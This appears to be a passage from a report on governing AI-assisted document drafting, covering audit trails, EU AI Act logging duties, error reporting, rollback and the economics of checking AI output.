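| Sources retrieved | None | Whether the citation came from a document or the model's memory |
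| Output | Paragraphs 12 to 19 as the tool wrote them | Whether the tool made the error |
| Edits | The analyst shortened paragraph 17 | Whether a person introduced or worsened it |
| Checks and results | Sources opened for paragraphs 12 to 16; none for 17 to 19 | Which check failed or never took place |
| Approver | The director, 20 March | Who accepted the gap in the checks |
| Places of publication | Website; emailed to a second authority | Who needs a correction |

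Two of these entries show that the tool retrieved no sources and that nobody checked the paragraph, which explains most of the failure. A simple program could have flagged both before the director signed, so the trail can also be useful before publication.

A document's version history is not an audit trail, because it records only who changed which words and when. If the analyst pastes in a paragraph from an AI tool, the history attributes the text to her. It doesn't include the prompt or a list of sources, or show whether anybody opened those sources. A vendor's usage log may show that her account sent a request at 10:14 and what the request cost, but not which document the answer went into. To link the history and the log, the authority can give each document a number and require it in the AI request, the record of checks and the approval form.

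Setting up the technical part of an audit trail can take little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company where two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source program that records a language model's inputs, outputs, delays and costs, in about 32 hours of combined work. However, the log identified only the customer organisation behind each request, not the person who verified the result. People have to record their checks themselves, even when software logs its own activity automatically.

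The record is harder to assemble when several AI agents share a task because, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, each agent's log contains only part of the decision. The paper suggests a protocol for linking the logs but leaves the formal specification to later work. In the meantime, an organisation can at least make every agent record the same document number.

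### Making changes to the record visible

An audit trail is weak evidence if somebody can quietly rewrite it after a complaint. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small program that makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. The program calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

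*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If someone changes "not checked" to "checked" in entry 12, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. Replacing that fingerprint breaks the match at entry 13, and each further replacement breaks the next entry, to the end of the file. An auditor can recalculate the chain and find the first mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole file could still recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that looks intact. The authority can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping services and digital signatures for stronger protection.

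None of this ensures the entries are true. A checker can record that she opened a source when she didn't, and the entry will still be valid. So the record of an important check should include the supporting sentence from the source.

### How much time a trail can save

Suppose the authority learns that the search function in version 5.2 was faulty for two weeks in March and presented withdrawn papers as current. Staff worked on 900 documents in that time, and rechecking all of them at half an hour each would take 450 hours. With the log, staff can identify the 34 documents to which the faulty version contributed, and rechecking those would take 17 hours.

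The saving depends on how detailed the log is. If the log recorded only that staff had used "an AI tool", and they had used one for 300 of the documents, the recheck would take 150 hours.

It also depends on whether the log is complete. If the log captured only 85% of the uses, about 40 documents were affected, and six of them are among the 866 that look safe. A random sample of 50 from those 866 would have only a 30% chance of including any of the six. The authority should therefore ask staff where else they used the tool, including on personal accounts.

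Keeping the log takes time too. If people spend two minutes filling it in for each document, 900 documents a fortnight come to 780 hours a year. The log saves 433 hours in an incident like this one, so the authority would need almost two such incidents a year for the log to save as much time as it takes. If software fills in the version, prompt and sources, and people spend only 15 seconds on the rest, the yearly total falls to about 98 hours. This calculation leaves out the benefit to readers of a faster correction, which may matter more than the staff time.

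These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence about how real audit trails perform. Ojewale and colleagues built working software and described two hypothetical cases, but they did not measure whether an audit trail reduces errors or even speeds up an investigation. They suggest field experiments to test whether audit trails change people's behaviour.

Audit trails should make reconstruction faster, because searching a log takes less time than opening 900 documents. It is unproven whether they reduce AI errors. People might check more carefully when the record carries their names, or they might only become quicker at filling in the form. The authority can test the effect on speed in a day by timing staff as they trace 20 published claims, ten with the trail and ten without. Testing the effect on errors would take much longer, because it means checking a random sample of claims from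 teams with and without a trail.

A trail also shows the order of events, but not what caused them. In one of the hypothetical cases, a hospital finds that patients are getting follow-up tests late after an AI tool drafts their visit notes. The trail could show that someone changed the tool's template just before the delays began. Staff would still have to read the patients' charts to learn whether the new template left out the follow-up tests.

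### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Three articles divide up the work.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
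| 26 | Deployers, who use the system | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, monitor the system and report serious incidents |

Deployers must keep logs for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change this. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page in its online guide to the Act, adds that banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. It also states that a deployer must report a serious incident first to the provider, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

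None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus that amended the Act, gives two start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices

High-risk systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

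Most office drafting falls outside these duties because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the Annex III fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An assistant that drafts minutes, press releases or a report on missed appointments does none of this work. The same language model could become part of a high-risk system if an employer used it to screen job applicants, as examined in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). The health authority's tool for sorting referral letters might also qualify, so the authority should get legal advice. The separate duty under Article 50 to label some published text applies whether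 or not a system is high-risk.

Even for high-risk systems, the law requires much less than the nine entries in the table. The European Commission's *Article 12* shows that the Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Other high-risk systems need only be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system.

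A log can therefore comply with Article 12 and still be of little use to an investigator. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that such a log may fail to show whether a person could effectively oversee a particular decision. For a faulty fortnight like the one in March, the most important entry is which version of the model was running, but according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the Act doesn't define a method for proving this.

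Voluntary standards fill some of the gaps. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Under that standard, logs of security-critical actions that an AI system initiates should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision. A sign-off record needs nearly the same information, although the standard was not written for claims in a report. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links record-keeping to three international standards, ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 24970, and recommends version records and a deletion policy. It cites Article 18 for the duty to keep logs, but that duty is in Article 19.

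### The costs of keeping records

Prompts can contain patients' names and diagnoses, so a full log may become a second, less protected copy of confidential files. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording metadata, such as times and version numbers, rather than full text, and redacting personal details. But if the log keeps only a fingerprint of the prompt, an investigator can't see what the analyst asked for.

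The authority could keep full prompts and outputs for a year, with restricted access. It could keep the short record of versions, checks, approvals and recipients for as long as people rely on the document. Six months would often be too short. Deloitte's Australian report, for example, needed a second round of corrections seven months after the date on its cover.

The log also shows how many requests each employee makes and how long she spends on each check. A manager can use those times to find out whether a check took place, but might also be tempted to rank staff by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers. Staff who feel watched may also switch to AI tools on their own phones, and the trail will then miss the uses that most need tracing. The authority could let managers open the log only to investigate a particular document,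 and record each time they do so.

Lawyers may worry that an opponent will obtain the log in a lawsuit. Public bodies also face freedom-of-information requests, which is how Deloitte's emails to the Australian department became public. It would be embarrassing if the log showed that the director approved the report when nobody had checked paragraphs 17 to 19. But without the log, the authority couldn't prove that it had checked the rest of the report.

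Haber proposes a "safe harbour" that would protect professionals from liability for certain AI errors if they could show they had followed the latest guidance. That would give them a strong reason to keep records. Under any system, deleting old logs on a fixed schedule is much easier to defend than deleting them after a complaint arrives.

A log is most likely to be wasted because nobody reads it. A busy AI system can generate millions of records, far too many for a person to read. The authority can have a program send an alert in a few cases, such as when a paragraph contains citations although the tool retrieved no sources, or when someone gives approval while checks are still open. One named person should have to respond to each alert.

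### Reporting errors without blame

An analyst who discovers an invented citation in her own published report is more likely to tell her manager if the authority punishes only concealment and false entries, not honest mistakes. The same is true of disclosing AI use.

*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites Edmondson's study of 51 manufacturing teams, in which teams whose members felt safe to speak up also showed more behaviour that helps people learn. This association in factories doesn't prove that blame-free reporting reduces AI errors in offices. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi describe the evidence specific to AI as still emerging.

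A useful incident report can be short. It needs to quote the wrong sentence and state how it got in, how far it spread, who found it and which check should have caught it. Staff should also report near misses, such as a fabricated citation that a checker removed before approval. Near misses expose the same weaknesses as published errors, but nobody outside the organisation has relied on them.

Reviewers should then ask why each safeguard let the error through. For the 38% claim, the prompt was written as if evidence existed, the tool had no library, the checker stopped at paragraph 16, and the director signed although the record showed the gap. Changing any of these might have stopped the error, but telling the analyst to be more careful would change none of them.

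Managers shouldn't treat a low number of reports as a success. Suppose staff make 40 errors a month and report 10% of them, which gives four reports. A year later they make 30 errors a month and report half, which gives 15. Reports have almost quadrupled although errors have fallen by a quarter. To find out whether errors are falling, the authority has to check a random sample of claims in its published documents.

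### Rehearsals and rollback

The authority can practise its response before a real incident. A manager picks a true claim from an old report and tells the team to treat it as false. The team then drafts a warning, lists every document that uses the claim and names the people to contact, while someone records how long each step takes. The team will soon notice any entries missing from the audit trail.

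Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi recommend rehearsing for periods when the AI tool is unavailable or produces poor output. They also warn that a team can look well coordinated even though every difficult case goes to the same specialist. One rehearsal should therefore take place while that specialist is on leave.

Drills probably need repeating. A review of 37 studies found that workplace resilience training had a small effect soon after the course, 0.26 standard deviations, which had shrunk to 0.07 at later follow-up. The training covered resilience in general, so these results give only a rough idea of how quickly people lose the skill of tracing errors.

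Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state that worked. With an AI tool, the fault may lie in the model, the instructions, the settings or the document library, so the authority needs a dated copy of each part it controls. The trail should record each change and who may reverse it. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi point out that detecting a fault has limited value when nobody is allowed to pause the system. At least one person on duty should be able to suspend the tool without calling a meeting.

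Sometimes the authority can't go back to the older model because the vendor has withdrawn it. Staff then have to draft without AI until a replacement passes the authority's tests, which is another reason to practise drafting unaided.

Rolling back the tool doesn't correct its earlier output, so the 34 documents still need rechecking. If the March report was in the authority's library, someone should also look for later drafts that relied on it. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (Zhao, Li and Zhang, 2026) includes logging, version management and rollback among its remedies for this kind of contamination, but the framework is theoretical.

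### Learning from other organisations' errors

A single organisation sees only a few of the ways a tool can fail. Following aviation's example, Haber proposes a national clearing house that would collect anonymised reports of AI errors from lawyers, doctors, engineers and financial professionals. It would publish regular summaries of common errors, effective checks and new weaknesses in models.

Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have sent confidential safety reports to NASA since 1976. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish the people who report. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, navigation and training have improved too, so the accident record can't show how much of the gain came from reporting. Voluntary reports also show how things go wrong, but not how often. Hospitals have reporting schemes too, yet reviews of patient records still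 find harm that staff did not report.

Part of aviation's approach should transfer well to AI. Thousands of organisations use the same few models, so a fault that one organisation reports may affect the others. For example, a clearing house could circulate the package names that Churilov found several models inventing, so that software teams could block them.

Other conditions are less favourable. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it at once, but an analyst may never learn that a citation was invented. Anonymity is also harder to protect, because anyone can search for a sentence quoted from a published report. An incident report is of limited use to others if the sender can't say which version of the tool was involved, so the clearing house would depend on organisations keeping good audit trails. The clearing house could supplement the AI Act's compulsory reports of serious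 incidents, which probably won't include many near misses.

Haber also wants professional licensing boards, as a condition of their authority, to update their guidance every two years on checking AI output. Professionals could learn about new kinds of failure through the courses they already have to take. Laws on AI would either expire after a set period or be reviewed every three years.

Regular reviews are sensible, but two years is a long time in this field, as the rise in AA-Omniscience scores within one year shows. Guidance written for one generation of models could overstate some risks of the next and miss others. A safe harbour tied to that guidance might then protect professionals who carried out outdated checks.

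An organisation doesn't have to wait for its licensing board. The health authority can review its checks whenever it changes the version of its tool, after any error that reaches the public, and at least once a year. At each review it should also look for checks to drop, such as one that has caught nothing all year. Before dropping a check, it should plant a few errors to confirm that the check still works.

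## Comparing the stages by cost, checking and evidence

To decide whether to drop one check and strengthen another, an organisation has to compare measures that act at different times and take up different people's hours. The last column of this table shows the strongest kind of evidence available that measures at each stage reduce errors or stop them spreading: an experiment, observation of real practice, individual cases, or none.

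| Stage | What to verify | Whom to tell | Who bears the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The tool's answers to questions with known answers | Staff, about which tools and tasks are allowed | The organisation, at each new version; staff, when the tool refuses | Experiment, on tools rather than organisations |
| Interception | Important claims against their sources, and the draft against a list of topics | The checker, about which passages AI drafted | Checkers, on every draft | Experiment, mostly in medicine |
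| Controlled adoption | The record of checks, and a random sample of claims | The approver, about anything unchecked; clients or the public where a contract or law requires it | Senior staff, and anyone waiting for the document | Observation, mostly of software teams |
| Correction | Whether each conclusion stands without the flawed material | Everyone who relied on the document | The organisation and its readers | Observation of retracted papers; otherwise cases only |
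| Resilience | Whether staff can trace a claim through the log | Staff, and other users of the same tool | Everyone who fills in the log | None that it reduces errors |

The person who saves time by using AI rarely does the checking. At the health authority, the analyst finishes her draft a day sooner, a colleague spends that day checking its sources, and readers who copied the 38% figure bear the consequences of what both of them missed. Small organisations are worse off because, as Haber points out, thorough verification procedures are often out of reach for people who practise alone.

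### How many errors reach the reader

A simple formula combines the three stages before publication:

errors published = errors drafted × share that passes prevention × share that passes the draft check × share that passes approval.

Suppose the report on missed appointments would contain ten errors if the authority did nothing to prevent them. The percentages below are invented to show how the calculation works.

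| Stage | Share of errors that passes | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | – | 10 |
| Prevention removes 40% | 0.60 | 6 |
| The draft check catches 60% | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| The approver rechecks a random 20% of claims and catches 90% of the errors there | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The approver's share is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, because she can catch errors only in the claims she looks at. If she corrects the errors she finds and then signs, the authority publishes about two errors per report on average.

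Some reports will have more than two errors and some none. If errors get through independently, with an average of *m* per report, the chance that a report is published with none is roughly *e*^(−*m*) (the Poisson approximation). With *m* = 1.97, about 86% of reports will be published with at least one error, even though each of the three stages seems respectable on its own.

Raising the draft check's catch rate from 60% to 90% would leave 0.49 errors on average and a 39% chance of publishing at least one. Raising prevention by the same 30 percentage points, from 40% to 70%, would leave 0.98 errors. Extending the approver's sample from 40 claims to 100 would leave 1.32 errors and take her another six hours, at six minutes a claim. The draft check is the best stage to improve in this example because it covers every claim and still misses 40% of the errors.

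The approver can also catch more errors with the same sample by sending the whole draft back for a repeat check whenever she finds an error. She would return about 35% of drafts. If the repeat check also catches 60% of the remaining errors, the average number left per draft would fall from 1.97 to about 1.55.

The formula leaves out correction and resilience because they affect how long a published error lasts. If 1.97 errors each stay uncorrected for 24 months, readers are exposed to about 47 error-months. Finding and correcting them within three months cuts that to six, while the better draft check alone cuts it to 12. This comparison overstates the benefit of correction, since many readers see a report in its first weeks and never return to it. But it suggests that looking for errors after publication can help as much as another check before it.

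### When two checks miss the same errors

If one checker finds 60% of errors, adding a second who also finds 60% would leave 6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.96 errors before approval. This assumes that the second checker is as likely to find an error the first one missed as any other error.

That is rarely true, even when the two checkers don't confer. Suppose three of the six errors are easy to find, such as citations that no database contains, and any checker catches 90% of them. The other three are hard, such as an overstated result from a real trial, and any checker catches 30%. Each checker would still catch 60% of the original six. After the first check, an average of 0.3 easy errors and 2.1 hard ones remain. Because most of these are hard, the second checker catches only 37.5% of them, leaving 1.5 errors.

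| Second check | Errors before approval | Errors published | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.97 | 86% |
| Misses unrelated to the first checker's | 0.96 | 0.79 | 54% |
| Finds the same errors easy and hard | 1.5 | 1.23 | 71% |
| Misses exactly the same errors | 2.4 | 1.97 | 86% |

The table's 90% catch rate for the approver's sample is generous, because most of the errors left by then are hard to catch. Each share in the formula should be based on the errors that reach that stage. For example, a new tool that doesn't invent citations removes mostly easy errors, so checkers will probably catch a smaller share of the rest even if they work as before.

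A second check is therefore most useful when it catches the errors the first one tends to miss. A reference checker followed by a person who reads the sources will usually catch more errors than two people who both look up titles.

### Measuring the real catch rate

The authority can replace the invented percentages with an estimate by planting errors in a draft and counting how many the checker finds. If she finds 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. The formula gives 3.0 published errors at 39% and 1.1 at 78%, so a single test of this size isn't enough to distinguish a good check from a poor one. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either side of the estimate takes about 90 planted errors.

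The authority could plant five errors in each of 18 reports. Spreading them out also makes the test more realistic, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Adding 20 errors to a draft that normally has six would make them unusually common. Whoever plants the errors must keep a list and confirm before approval that all of them have been removed.

The kind of error planted matters as much as the number. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted wrong figures in one-page briefs about three companies and had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check them against the companies' filings. The model caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company in the brief, which visibly appeared twice, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period. An authority that plants mostly obvious errors will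 overrate its checkers. It should plant the kinds of error found in its own incident reports, and sometimes delete a necessary paragraph to test whether checkers notice omissions.

The catch rate also depends on how much checking is done. Each brief had nine figures, and the model caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one line of a filing, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A catch rate measured when the checker had plenty of time therefore won't hold when a deadline is close.

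Two reviewers can produce an estimate without planted errors by using the same overlap method that the authority could use to recheck a published report. In that example, lists of six and five errors with three in common gave an estimated total of ten. The first reviewer found three of the second's five errors, which gives an estimated catch rate of 60%, and the second found three of the first's six, or 50%. A small change in the overlap changes these estimates considerably. With two shared errors the estimated total would be 15, and with four it would be 7.5.

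The method underestimates the total when the same errors are easy for both reviewers to find. If there are ten errors, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of five and a 30% chance of finding each of the other five, each reviewer will find six on average. They will have 4.5 in common, so the estimate will be about eight. The method can overestimate the total if the reviewers divide the work, with one concentrating on citations and the other on arithmetic, because they will then find few of the same errors.

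The authority can test the whole calculation by checking a random sample of claims from published reports. If the formula predicts two errors per report and the sample implies five, the most likely explanation is that the authority's checks miss the same errors.

### What flawed drafts cost colleagues

Many flawed drafts never reach the public, but colleagues still have to deal with them. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) popularised the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't advance the task. In a survey of 1,150 full-time American employees, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. Recipients reported spending an average of one hour and 56 minutes on each instance.

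Their Harvard Business Review article turns those times and the employees' self-reported salaries into a cost of $186 a month, and more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. The second figure follows from the first only if $186 is the cost per affected employee:

$186 × 12 months × 10,000 employees × 41% ≈ $9.15 million.

If the cost were $186 a month for every employee, the total would be $22.3 million. BetterUp, the coaching company whose research arm ran the survey with Stanford's Social Media Lab, nevertheless describes the $186 as a monthly cost "per employee" beside the $9 million. A manager who multiplied it by her whole staff would get a total almost two and a half times what the survey's own method would give.

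Even the $9 million is a poor estimate of what AI costs. Recipients had to guess how long they spent and whether AI was the cause. BetterUp also has an interest in the result, since an infographic about the survey promotes the company's platform. One of the researchers told AB, the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, that the nearly two hours was only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, AI accounts for about a sixth of the time, or roughly $1.6 million of the $9 million. Neither figure subtracts the time that senders saved.

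*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower question in a more recent survey at the software company JetBrains. Of 299 respondents, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among others, which fits the idea that the burden moves up to the people who approve work.

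These are also estimates from memory, made by staff at a company that sells AI coding tools. But the survey shows why an organisation can misjudge its savings. Technical staff who rated a coding agent reported that it had saved them a median of ten hours in the past week, but the question didn't cover the time their colleagues spent dealing with the results. An organisation should measure both the time spent producing a document and the time recipients spend dealing with that same document.

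The damage may also build up if staff stop trusting internal documents. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) reports Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport's argument that companies suffer "knowledge decay" in this way, but notes that no controlled study has tested it.

### Why checking becomes the bottleneck

Better models make drafts cheaper to produce, but a person still needs almost as long to open a source and read it. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), computing power lowers the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying it rises as experts become scarcer and mistakes take longer to show. The paper predicts that organisations will release unverified work because waiting for a check is too expensive.

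Pay and promotion make this worse. Fahn and Li argue that employers reward documents and slides, which managers can see, while careful checking takes effort and is mostly invisible. They recommend letting people earn promotion by finding subtle errors. They also warn that people scrutinise work less once an algorithm has checked it, which can offset some of the benefit of automated review.

Timings from OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from professional tasks, give an idea of the limit this sets. Lijo reports that an expert needs 404 minutes for an average task in one part of the test, while GPT-5 drafts it in about 4.5 minutes and the draft takes 109 minutes to review. Even if every draft were perfect, the work including review would be at most 3.6 times as fast (404 / 113.5). If the expert has to redo every draft that isn't at least as good as her own work, it is only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5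 is more than a year old, and a newer model could reduce the drafting time and the number of drafts redone, but the review time will fall only if drafts become easier to check.

Lijo also has a mathematical model of how long a sensible person should check. Suppose a share *q* of drafts contain an error, finding one takes *κ* minutes on average, repairing it takes *R* minutes, and an error that escapes costs *c* minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only while the chance that the draft still hides an error is above

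*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*),

and the best checking time is *κ* × ln(*q* / *q*†). With five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and ten hours to clean up after an escape, *q*† is about 0.85%. A tool that errs in 10% of drafts then deserves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, and one that errs in 2% deserves about four.

In both cases the checker stops when the remaining risk reaches 0.85%. A better tool therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the errors published, until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors quicker to find, for example by putting the supporting passage beside each claim, lowers *q*†, so the organisation publishes fewer errors. This prediction assumes a checker who calculates perfectly. Lijo's experiment could not really test it, because the AI reviewer missed nothing in the drafts where the prediction applied.

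The experiment did show that a checker can let errors through when it trusts a tool too much. Lijo gave the AI reviewer 40 briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked every brief and no error got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. The study has a single author and tested one AI model, so its results may not apply to people. Still, a manager who passes on a vendor's flattering error rate could lead checkers to stop looking, and it is safer to give them the authority's own measured rate.

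In Lijo's mathematical model, trusting a tool too much also leads to a larger loss than trusting it too little. In the example above, an organisation that believes the tool errs ten times less often than it does loses about 33 minutes per draft, including the losses from escaped errors, compared with seven minutes if it believes the tool errs ten times more often than it does.

Queues add a cost that average times hide. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to AI-assisted work. If tasks arrive at random at a rate *λ*, and each takes a person *m* minutes on average, the average wait before she starts on one is

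*W* = *λq* / (2(1 − *λm*)),

where *q* now stands for the average of the squared task times. Squaring gives a few very long tasks a great deal of weight.

Suppose the authority's letters to patients take exactly 30 minutes each by hand, and a new one is needed every 40 minutes on average. The average letter then waits 45 minutes before work on it starts. With AI, checking a draft takes 15 minutes, but 5% of letters go out with an error that later takes four hours to put right. The average time per letter falls to 27 minutes, but the average wait rises to 133 minutes because the occasional long correction holds up the letters behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap the "variance wedge".

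In their model, when work piles up, each minute of checking delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who wants to keep the queue short will rationally let more drafts through unchecked. This result is theoretical, not measured, but it fits the company that He and colleagues studied, where approvals without comment grew as each reviewer's load doubled. Urging reviewers to be more careful won't help much in that situation, but starting fewer documents might.

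### Matching the checks to the stakes

Haber accepts that checking everything in every profession would be impractical and wants oversight where errors do most damage. A rough calculation shows where that is. Checking a claim pays when

*p* × *d* × *c* > *t*,

where *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* the catch rate, *c* the cost of publishing the error and *t* the time the check takes. After prevention, six of the report's 200 claims are wrong, so *p* is 3%. If a six-minute check catches 90% of errors, it pays when a published error would cost more than about 220 minutes, or just under four hours.

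Low-stakes work, such as lists of ideas or notes for a meeting, falls below that line. Few people use it, and anyone can correct it. The author should read the text, run a reference checker if it has citations, and tell recipients that nobody has checked it further. The stakes rise as soon as somebody copies a sentence from the notes into a report, so the warning must stay with the text.

Most published reports have medium stakes, meaning an error could waste days of work but the organisation can still undo the damage. The table compares three ways of producing the health authority's report, again with invented hours. Writing by hand is assumed to leave one error, and the AI-assisted versions leave the numbers of errors calculated earlier.

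| Method | Staff hours | Errors published | Total hours if each error costs 5 | Total hours if each error costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 50 | 1 | 55 | 90 |
| AI with a quick check (catches 60%) | 30 | 1.97 | 40 | 109 |
| AI with a thorough check (catches 90%) | 40 | 0.49 | 42 | 60 |

The quick check takes slightly less time overall than the other options when errors can be corrected quickly, but by far the most when corrections are slow. It takes longer overall than the thorough check once correcting an error takes more than about seven hours, and longer than writing by hand once it takes more than about 21. Forty hours is a reasonable estimate for one error, since two people who each recheck 200 published claims will spend that long before they write to any readers. The authority should therefore check every claim in a report like this if it can. If it can't, it should put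 the 40 most important claims through the full check, run every citation through a reference checker and have the approver draw her random sample.

High-stakes errors can injure someone, cost them their liberty or livelihood, or take effect before anyone can correct them, so their harm shouldn't be measured in hours. Two people should check every claim that could affect the outcome, with at least one working from the sources without AI, and the approver should refuse anything they haven't finished checking. The authority shouldn't rely on later correction at all. West Midlands Police, for example, corrected their account of the invented West Ham match only after Aston Villa had played Maccabi Tel Aviv without away supporters.

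The organisation needs evidence that the tool rarely fails on a given kind of document before it stops checking that kind. For Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, that means 352 consecutive fully checked drafts without an error.

Sometimes doing the work by hand takes less time than using AI. Bartolucci and Vivo's condition for using AI is that review time plus expected rework is less than the time the work takes by hand. If the authority's letters needed 20 minutes of checking instead of 15, with the same 5% chance of four hours' rework, each would take 32 minutes on average, compared with 30 by hand, however fast the AI wrote it.

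In an experiment with management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task that looked ordinary but was just beyond what GPT-4 could do. Lijo reports that consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% of them got it right. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. Using AI therefore saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but added 0.245 wrong answers, so it saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to discover and undo. Newer models would probably manage that task, but every model has tasks just beyond its ability, and the consultants had no reliable way to tell that this was one of them.

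For rare tasks, testing an AI tool may take more time than the tool saves. If marking 100 test questions takes ten hours and AI saves 20 minutes per document, the authority has to produce 30 documents to recover the time spent marking, and it has to test again with the next version of the tool. If the authority writes a report only once a year, the analyst may as well write it herself.
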